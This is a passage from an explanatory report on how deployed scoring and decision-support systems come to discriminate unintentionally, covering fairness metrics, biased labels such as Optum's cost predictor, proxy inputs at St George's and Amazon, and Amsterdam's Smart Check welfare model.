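# Unintended discrimination by deployed AI decision-support systems and assistants, and how it is found and corrected

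## Deployed decision-support systems and what counts as unintended discrimination

A decision-support system is software that gives scores, rankings or advice used to make decisions about people. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, employers to sort job applications, and advertising platforms to decide who sees advertisements for jobs or flats. An assistant is a decision-support system built on a language model that people use by conversing with it or giving it written instructions. Unintended discrimination occurs when such a system disadvantages a protected group although nobody meant it to. A protected group consists of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability.

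Organisations have good reasons for using this software. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, cites many comparisons in which statistical models made more accurate decisions than human experts on fixed tasks. In a 2002 study of mortgage lending, automated underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. So a decision-support system can also reduce disparities that arise from human judgement.

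### One applicant's path through a system

Suppose Ana applies for a job at a call centre that receives more applications than its recruiters can read. The employer wants people who stay, so it uses software to predict who will leave early. This invented case follows an example in d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta's *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists about discrimination.

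The inputs are Ana's education, years of experience and postcode, taken from her form. The label is the recorded quantity that the system learns to predict, in this case whether each past employee left within two years. In training, the software searches the records of past employees for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label, and stores the result as a set of weights. It uses those weights to turn Ana's form into a score, say a 60 per cent chance of leaving. The software flags, selects or refers anyone whose score is above a threshold. The employer has set the threshold at 50 per cent, so a flag appears beside Ana's name. A recruiter could still ring her, but has several hundred forms left to read and moves on, so the outcome for Ana is a rejection.

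People made choices throughout this process. Somebody decided to count leaving within two years as a sign of a poor hire, although the employer could have looked at how well people handled calls. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the similar example of "creditworthiness", a concept that arose because lenders needed a way to decide whom to lend to. Somebody also chose to include the postcode, which may serve as a stand-in, an input that carries information about a protected trait, even though the form has no question about race.

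Before a launch, developers usually test a system on old records whose outcomes they already know, so mistakes don't keep anyone from getting a job. A system is deployed when end users, not just its developers, are working with it. Its mistakes then affect real people, who may differ from those in the old records. Deployment also creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that it or its successor learns from. Ana never joins the company, so the company never learns whether she would have stayed, and the next version of the software trains without that information.

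Deployment also exposes faults that nobody had thought to test for. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) points out that developers can only check for biases they have anticipated. It quotes a technology worker on how problems usually come to light: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas adopted to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. Many of them lost hours although their health had not changed. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault, despite continuing complaints. A lawsuit eventually revealed that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. In this report, a correction is a deliberate change to a deployed system's goal, data,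 code, threshold or use, made because of such a finding.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and European law has close counterparts in direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. In an example from d'Alessandro and colleagues, a lender who refuses an applicant for being African American commits disparate treatment. Their classic example of disparate impact is "redlining", in which a lender refuses everyone in certain postcodes.

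The two concepts call for different measurements. Write *A* for the decision (1 for a job offer, 0 for none), *S* for membership of the protected group and *X* for everything else about the applicant. Disparate treatment concerns the difference

E[*A* | *S* = 1, *X* = *x*] − E[*A* | *S* = 0, *X* = *x*],

that is, how the expected decision changes when only group membership changes. With software this is easy to check, because an auditor can run the same form twice with that one entry altered. A paired test extends the idea: it compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Disparate impact starts from the cruder difference E[*A* | *S* = 1] − E[*A* | *S* = 0], the gap between the groups as they actually are. If the call centre's software takes neither race nor any sign of it apart from the postcode, altering a "race" entry changes nothing,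 and the gap between the groups can still be large.

A disparity between groups does not prove intent to discriminate. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that in many US cities, the share of White residents whose neighbourhood had the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said that it had based its decisions on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. The textbook's *Introduction* argues that Amazon's account and the disparity can both be true, and that the remaining questions are whether the disparity is harmful and whether it is justified.

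This is why civil-rights organisations rely so heavily on disparate impact when it comes to software. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) calls laws against disparate treatment inadequate here because developers rarely set out to discriminate and outsiders can seldom inspect their models. Derek Mobley's lawsuit supports this view. He is an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression who applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's screening platform and got none of them. According to the organisation's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the court dismissed his disparate-treatment claim because there were no signs of intent, but let the disparate-impact claims go forward.

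In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that disparate-impact liability in employment covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under this much narrower reading, American employment law would hardly cover unintended discrimination, although the burden on the people affected would be the same.

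### Harms that lie close by

Deliberate misuse can harm the same groups as unintended discrimination. Hoffmann describes TikTok users who reported posts by minority creators in large numbers, knowing that enough reports trigger automatic removal. The moderation software burdened a minority, but the people filing the reports intended that result, so the remedy has to deal with them.

A system that misjudges everyone equally often is inaccurate but not discriminatory. The distinction is not always clear, because an error can affect some groups more than others. The Arkansas software made a calculation error, but it affected people with particular medical conditions, and disability is a protected trait.

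Offensive output demeans a group without withholding anything from its members, as when a Google app labelled photographs of Black Americans as gorillas. The textbook, following the scholar Kate Crawford, calls this a representational harm and contrasts it with an allocative harm, in which a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. Unintended discrimination in decisions about people is mainly allocative. An assistant can cause both kinds of harm, and one whose output is inoffensive can still rank women's applications lower.

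### A justified burden, and a burden left in place

A haulage firm's software might reject every applicant who has no licence to drive heavy lorries, when fewer women than men hold one. The rule is neutral and burdens women, but it is not disparate impact, because nobody can legally do the job without the licence. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978, state the principle in a heading: "Procedure Having Adverse Impact Constitutes Discrimination Unless Justified". The next heading in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) adds a qualification about suitable alternatives. If the firm also required five unbroken years of driving, it would shut out many women who took time off to raise children. If drivers with a gap in their record turned out to be just as safe, the firm would have a less burdensome rule available and would lose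 its justification. A rule that was acceptable when a firm adopted it can therefore become unacceptable once somebody finds a better one.

An independent monitor examined the AI lending model of Upstart, an American company, and found no stand-ins for race. But the model approved Black applicants at lower rates, and the monitor identified changes that would narrow the gap. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Upstart adopted the monitor's advice on testing but declined to change the model, saying its predictions would become less accurate. The monitor judged the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful."

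The gap is still unintended in one sense. Nothing in the account suggests that Upstart wanted fewer Black borrowers, and its stated reason was accuracy. But the company knew of the gap once the monitor reported it, and kept it despite having an alternative. "Unintended" describes what an operator is aiming at, not what it knows, so the label excuses very little. Upstart still needs a justification, and its dispute with the monitor was about whether it had one. If the company had kept the model because of the gap, the discrimination would have become intentional. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum for the same reason, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between accident and design.

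People can also be deliberately excluded for a trait that is not itself protected but is closely related to one that is. Harbor Group, a property company, and its vendor PERQ were sued over a chatbot configured to turn away applicants with government housing vouchers. The exclusion was deliberate, and federal housing law does not forbid it. The plaintiffs relied on its racial effect, since voucher holders are disproportionately Black, and the companies settled.

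### One set of figures, several verdicts

Suppose that during a trial period the call-centre employer hired every applicant and recorded who left within two years. Without such a trial, it could never learn how the people it rejected would have done. To keep the arithmetic short, the software gives only two scores, a 60 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of leaving, and flags everyone with the higher one. In normal use, the employer would reject flagged applicants. All the figures are invented.

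| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, and left | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but stayed | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, but left | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and stayed | 720 | 540 |

The selection rate is the share of applicants who get through. It is 80 per cent in group A (800 out of 1,000) and 60 per cent in group B (600 out of 1,000). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for the disparity itself (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Here the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, so the software fails the four-fifths rule.

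The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be flagged, here those who stayed. It is 80 out of 800 (10 per cent) in group A and 160 out of 700 (about 23 per cent) in group B. A reliable worker from group B is therefore more than twice as likely as one from group A to lose the job because of a wrong prediction.

A recruiter who wants to know how often a flag is wrong can use the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. The rate is 40 per cent in both groups (80 out of 200 in group A and 160 out of 400 in group B), so by this measure the software treats them alike.

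The false positive share is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It is 8 per cent for group A and 16 per cent for group B. It is useful when being flagged is itself a burden, as with a fraud investigation, because it shows how much of a community has been investigated needlessly.

The software is perfectly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Among people with the higher score, 60 per cent of group A (120 of 200) and 60 per cent of group B (240 of 400) left. Among those with the lower score, 10 per cent of each group left.

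A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise this product as calibrated, with equally trustworthy flags for both groups, even though it wrongly rejects reliable people from group B at more than double the rate for group A. Calibration and false positive rates conflict here because 30 per cent of people in group B leave, compared with 20 per cent in group A. The disparity could remain even if the product passed the four-fifths rule. If the software flagged 350 people in group B, with the same share of leavers at each score, the ratio of selection rates would rise to 65/80, or 0.81, which is a pass. The false positive rate in group B would still be about 19 per cent, nearly twice that of group A.

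This happened with COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. According to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as White ones. Its defenders replied that it was equally calibrated for both groups. Buyl and De Bie caution that records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, and that even the error rates are unreliable where the police watch one group more closely. The call centre has the same problem if people in group B leave because their supervisors treat them badly, since the software would then be predicting the supervisors' conduct, even if it was very well calibrated.

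Whether a disparity appears also depends on how applicants are grouped. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Within individual departments the gap largely disappeared, and some departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

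The four-fifths rule's official standing in the United States is weakening. The federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination at work, plans to rescind the guidelines themselves, though the National Law Review stresses that the agency's agenda only states its intent and does not change existing law.

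### Intent and timing in incident records

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reports of harm involving AI, gives some idea of how often such harm is unintended. It sorts incidents using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Of 988 sorted incidents, 560 are labelled "unintentional", 416 "intentional" and 12 "other". These totals cover all types of harm, including fraud and fake images. The category for unfair discrimination and misrepresentation contains 115 incidents. Exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups are separate categories.

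The labels need careful handling because software assigned them, and the database's description of the scheme is marked as provisional. They also depend on a definition of intent that gives odd results in a case like Upstart's. The scheme counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, so a gap that a lender knows about and tolerates could qualify. Hoffmann applies a different scheme to the same database and assumes that borderline harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same harm could therefore be labelled intentional under one scheme and unintentional under the other. Hoffmann also warns that the database over-represents events that attract attention because it depends on journalists. Scoring systems that turn down somewhat too many people from one group seldom get news coverage.

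The database labels 958 incidents, or 97 per cent, "post-deployment" and only 22 "pre-deployment". This imbalance is almost inevitable because the database collects harm from systems in use. The timing label marks the stage at which the harm occurred, but the cause may be much older. In Arkansas, people lost hours of care after the state switched to the algorithm, but the mistake lay in how the software calculated those hours. Ana's rejection would also count as post-deployment, though the employer had chosen its label and allowed the postcode as an input before she applied.

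## How a system that never sees race or sex comes to discriminate

The call centre's software had no entry for race, but it could still flag one group of applicants more often than another, for either of two reasons. The label it was trained to predict may differ from what the organisation wants to know, and differ more for one group. Or the other inputs may correlate with race or sex closely enough that the software sorts people by those traits anyway. A well-documented example of a misleading label comes from American health care.

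### Medical costs as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their family doctors. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the biggest, Optum's Impact Pro, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

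The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records, which outsiders seldom see together. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. Its developers had left out race. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

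The software predicted costs with good calibration. At the median score, Black patients' subsequent costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs, the label the software was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

But the hospital was looking for sick patients, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. This count depends on doctors having diagnosed the conditions, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. If doctors overlook more illness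 in Black patients, the count understates the gap.

This happens because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The gap was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as poor transport, work and childcare commitments, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a White doctor.

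A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. A more accurate cost predictor would not have helped, because the disparity was in the actual costs.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected access to the programme. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but a real system could not be sure of achieving it, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a predictor cannot know in advance.

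Family doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have made up for some of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with about 18.3 per cent if the programme had picked at random from among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Retraining the software on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method, excluding race, and changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each predictor on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

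| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each predictor did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the other two outcomes. The share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with the health label as with the cost label, a difference that a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy might have missed.

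After this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. To try to correct this, the researchers and the company kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

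The published result comes from a test on stored data, and it is unclear whether the corrected version ever reached patients. In 2019, the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a future round of development. In February 2024, Obermeyer told a US Senate hearing that he had rebuilt the algorithm with the company's technical teams without pay, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). None of the companies with cost-predicting tools of this kind had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today".

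### The case for predicting costs

Optum thanked the researchers for their work but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The company said that it had designed the model to predict cost and that the model was highly predictive of cost.

Predicting costs is a legitimate aim in itself. To set next year's budget, an insurer needs to know what its patients will cost, including the effect of any care they fail to get. A label based on health would produce the wrong figure. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost "reasonable" for care management, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the most expensive patients might benefit most. Predicting costs was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they did it.

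This defence is weaker when the score is used to decide who gets a nurse. The evidence the researchers cite suggests that care management prevents sudden deteriorations that would put patients in hospital, but increases spending on primary care and help at home, so it does not reduce costs overall. A manager who cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. According to the table, predicting avoidable costs captures more of them (21.5 against 18.7 per cent) and raises the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. That removes more than half of the difference in this share between the total-cost label and the health label, without sacrificing the programme's most plausible financial aim.

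Using chronic conditions instead of avoidable costs as the label raises the share of Black patients in the top group further, to 26.7 per cent, but that group then accounts for only 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs. Reasonable people could disagree about that choice. No label covers everything that matters to the people making the decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on software that advises human decision-makers, calls this problem "omitted payoffs bias". For example, a doctor might also want to know whether a patient lives alone, which neither costs nor a count of illnesses would show.

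Companies can make the problem worse by how they describe their products. In his testimony, Obermeyer complained that many developers present cost predictions as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". A hospital that knew it was buying a cost forecast might hesitate to use it to ration care. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators sent Optum's parent company a letter calling the discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not". They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

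### Why biased labels are hard to notice

Labels are rarely perfect, but an imperfect label does not necessarily discriminate. If medical costs understated everyone's needs by the same proportion, ranking patients by cost would still put the sickest first. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) therefore uses the term "label bias" only for a systematic mismatch between the label and the quantity of interest that differs across groups. The mismatch can come from choosing the wrong quantity, such as costs instead of needs, or from measuring the right quantity badly. For example, pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and they are less accurate for Black patients.

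Choosing the wrong quantity to predict is "far more common" than predicting the right one badly, according to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues. That judgement is based on their experience with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care, rather than a survey. They describe the same problem in finance, where records contain people's incomes but not their creditworthiness, and in the arrest records used in criminal justice. Routine checks do not reveal it, because they compare the software's scores with the label, the quantity it was built to predict. Somebody has to say what the software should ideally predict and then look for data that measure it more closely. If no better label is available, the guide recommends collecting new data or suspending the software.

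The consultancy Milliman tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, using the Optum study's definition of bias, and found no indication of racial bias. Milliman had a commercial interest in the result, but the test suggests that risk models can avoid such bias.

A label that seems to measure health directly can still depend on access to a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates diabetes risk, using a label that records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the patient. Compared with a better measure, which also counted people whose blood tests showed the disease, the model underestimated the risk in every group. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. Including race and ethnicity as inputs did not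 solve the problem, because they helped the model predict who would get a diagnosis rather than who had the disease.

Here a blood test supplied the better measure, but often there is none, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes or who would have been a good employee. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls some measurement bias inevitable. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) propose modelling how the true outcome turns into the recorded label. The method makes predictions more accurate and can reduce disparities if researchers already know a lot about this process. If they know little, it reveals how much the predictions change under different assumptions, which can show an organisation that its label is too uncertain to rely on.

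A biased label also means that, contrary to common belief, an extra input can make predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person probably committed fewer offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. Software that learns from arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise this person's risk score, when the score should be lower.

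They also prove a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome (offending), *Y′* the label (arrest), *Z* the extra input (how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood) and *X* the other inputs (past arrests). Suppose that the predicted label changes linearly with *Z*. If

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)

have opposite signs, then leaving *Z* out makes predictions of the true outcome at least as accurate, and usually more so. In other words, among people with the same arrest record, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences. The developer can calculate the second covariance from the data. The first involves the unobserved outcome, so its sign is a matter of judgement about how policing works. If neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on behaviour, including it helps.

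### Inputs that stand in for sex or race

In many American cities, a person's neighbourhood is a clue to their race, so it can serve as a stand-in for race. An invented example shows how software can learn to use a stand-in. An employer wants to automate its choice of candidates for interview. In the past, 500 women and 500 men applied, all equally qualified, and managers invited 30 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men. The managers ignored career gaps, which were more common among the women.

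| | Applicants | Invited by the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a career gap | 200 | 60 |
| Women without a gap | 300 | 90 |
| Men with a career gap | 50 | 30 |
| Men without a gap | 450 | 270 |

The developers use the managers' invitations as the label and delete sex from the inputs, which leaves only whether an applicant has a career gap. The managers invited 90 of the 250 applicants with a gap (36 per cent) and 360 of the 750 without one (48 per cent), so the software gives people with a gap a lower score. The managers never held a gap against anyone, but most people with gaps were women, whom they invited less often.

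If the employer sets the threshold at 40 per cent and the same people apply again, the software will select everyone without a gap, which is 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. Deleting sex has made the outcome less unequal than the managers' choices, but the women's selection rate is still only 0.67 times the men's.

The developers could delete the career gap as well, but a real application contains many other clues, such as hobbies, job titles and part-time work. A combination of these can strongly indicate a person's sex, even though each may reveal little by itself. *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of consumer loans in which software inferred applicants' gender from other inputs with up to 91 per cent accuracy.

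Restoring sex as an input would by itself make matters worse in this example. The software would predict an invitation rate of 30 per cent for women and 60 per cent for men, and at the same threshold it would reject every woman. But the developers could train the software with sex as an input and then enter the same sex for everyone when scoring new applicants. With sex included, the career gap adds no predictive value, so training would give it no weight. All applicants would then get the same score, as equally qualified people should. This works this well only because the managers' bias was so simple.

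### St George's and Amazon

For years, St George's Hospital Medical School in London selected applicants using a program modelled on the decisions of biased selectors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to save work in choosing candidates for interview. The school also hoped it would make the choices more consistent. Franglen studied how the selectors decided and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 per cent correlation with theirs. By 1982, it was doing all the initial selection.

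The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth and counted it against applicants from ethnic minorities when scoring them. These applicants and women had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias but reproduced what the selectors had already been doing.

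The program was judged by how closely it agreed with the selectors, so a high correlation could not reveal that the selectors discriminated. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. In December 1986, two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced race discrimination law. The commission published its findings in February 1988. The school accepted them and revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. It also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

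The overall student numbers would not have revealed the problem. About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. A school can admit a larger share of minority students than its neighbours and still reject others because of their origin, particularly if more minority students apply there.

Amazon's recruiting tool is a clearer example of software finding stand-ins for sex by itself. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company had removed names and gender from the data, but the data came from its current employees, who were mostly men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation, reports that the tool, which a team had been developing since 2014, gave candidates one to five stars. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained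 the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs.

By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Its engineers changed the programs to ignore the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Engineers can easily remove the word "women's" once someone has spotted it, but a preference for "executed" is harder to spot, and also harder to condemn because the word might be relevant to the candidate's work.

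Amazon gave up the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Discrimination may not have been the only reason, since Arab News's version of the Reuters story adds that the technology was returning results "almost at random".

Accounts differ on how far Amazon used its tool. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, writes that the company "abandoned its use of the tool", whereas INSEAD Knowledge says Amazon found the bias before applying the tool to real candidates. Reuters calls it experimental. None of these accounts identifies anyone who was turned down for a job because of its ratings. Amazon's tool is therefore good evidence that software can find stand-ins for sex, but weak evidence of harm to applicants, for which St George's is the stronger case.

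### When including the trait reduces harm

When the label is accurate, leaving out a protected trait can hurt the group it is meant to protect. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example from lending, illustrated here with figures invented for this report. A lender approves applicants with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Among people with three years' work experience, 68 of the 80 men would repay (85 per cent), and 19 of the 20 women would (95 per cent).

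A model that has no data on sex scores 100 loan applicants with the same experience, 87 of whom would repay. It gives each of them a score of 87 per cent, and the lender refuses them all. A model that includes sex gives the women 95 per cent and the men 85 per cent, so the women get their loans. The first model gives the women a lower score because it relies on the repayment record of a group that is mostly men.

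One study simulated the effect of removing gender data from a lending model, using data from Home Credit, an international lender. It measured discrimination by comparing how often the model's approvals were correct for each gender. Removing gender data increased discrimination against women by a factor of nearly 2.8 and reduced profits by about 0.25 per cent. Using gender inferred from the other inputs reduced discrimination by almost 70 per cent. Here, the inputs that stood in for gender reduced the harm because the model used them to identify women it would otherwise have underrated.

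An obvious objection is that the lender would be refusing a man with three years' experience because of his sex, since a woman with the same record would get the loan. That fits the definition of disparate treatment, even though the men's prospects are no worse than under the blind model. According to INSEAD Knowledge, lenders in the United States may neither collect nor use gender data, while those in the European Union may collect it but not use it as an input for individual decisions. One alternative is to give women's records more weight in training. In the example, that could raise the score for three years' experience above the threshold for everyone. The lender would then approve both the women and the men, and more of its loans would go unpaid.

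A similar argument arose in medicine over the equations doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The equations use age, sex and a blood test, and older versions also included race, giving Black patients higher estimates than otherwise identical patients. Critics argued that this made Black patients look healthier than they were and could delay treatment or a transplant, and many hospitals dropped the adjustment. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reply that the adjustment had kept the estimates calibrated. Without it, the equations typically underestimated Black patients' kidney function, which may have led to unnecessary diagnoses. Researchers later replaced race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and the estimates were still roughly calibrated. If race is only a rough substitute for something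 measurable, measuring that thing directly avoids having to choose between leaving race out and keeping the estimates accurate.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) questions the case for leaving race out of medical predictions, because doctors would give up information about a patient's probable illness. It suggests that evidence could justify the omission if it showed that doctors' actual decisions depart from patients' interests in ways that worsen racial inequality.

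The value of including race in a model depends on how many decisions it changes. Coots and colleagues built two models of diabetes risk from a national health survey of about 18,000 people, one with race and ethnicity and one without. This time the label included blood tests. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating the risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. Even so, 94 per cent of people got the same screening advice from both models. Those whose advice changed were mostly close to the threshold for screening, where the benefits of a test barely exceed its drawbacks. Including race improved the overall result by only 0.2 per cent on a simplified measure of benefits and drawbacks. That calculation left out the possible harm of using race at all, such as stigma or the impression that racial differences in health are biological.

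Including race as an input can also carry a distortion in the records into the predictions. Coots and colleagues discuss a score that helps hospitals decide which patients with heart failure need intensive care. Black patients in the training data were less likely to die in hospital, so the score rates their risk as lower. This is possibly because Black patients who had reached specialist care tended to have better access to doctors already. In a hospital that mainly treats poor patients, the same adjustment might underestimate Black patients' risk and direct care away from them.

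An organisation that keeps a protected trait out of its model may still need to record it. At St George's, nobody could compare the share of minority students with the share of minority applicants, because the application form did not ask about race. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding the question so that schools could check their own decisions.

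## Why a system that passed its tests can discriminate in use

Developers can find a misleading label or an obvious stand-in before launch if they look for one. Amsterdam's city staff tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. They found a bias against migrants, removed it and tested again. But when the model began to score real applicants in 2023, a bias appeared in the opposite direction.

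### Smart Check and its first test

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The investigation may also delay payments. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which describes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Officials hoped that software would select fewer people for investigation, find errors in a larger share of them, and show less bias than the caseworkers.

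Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with possible stand-ins such as postcodes. The model turned the inputs into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. A flag did not stop a benefit. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the public Algorithm Register, set out a procedure in which one enforcement officer checked the flag, another investigated, and a third employee decided.

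The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and its code, found that more than 50 per cent of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers in the existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The training cases involved people who had already aroused suspicion, so they were a poor sample of all applicants.

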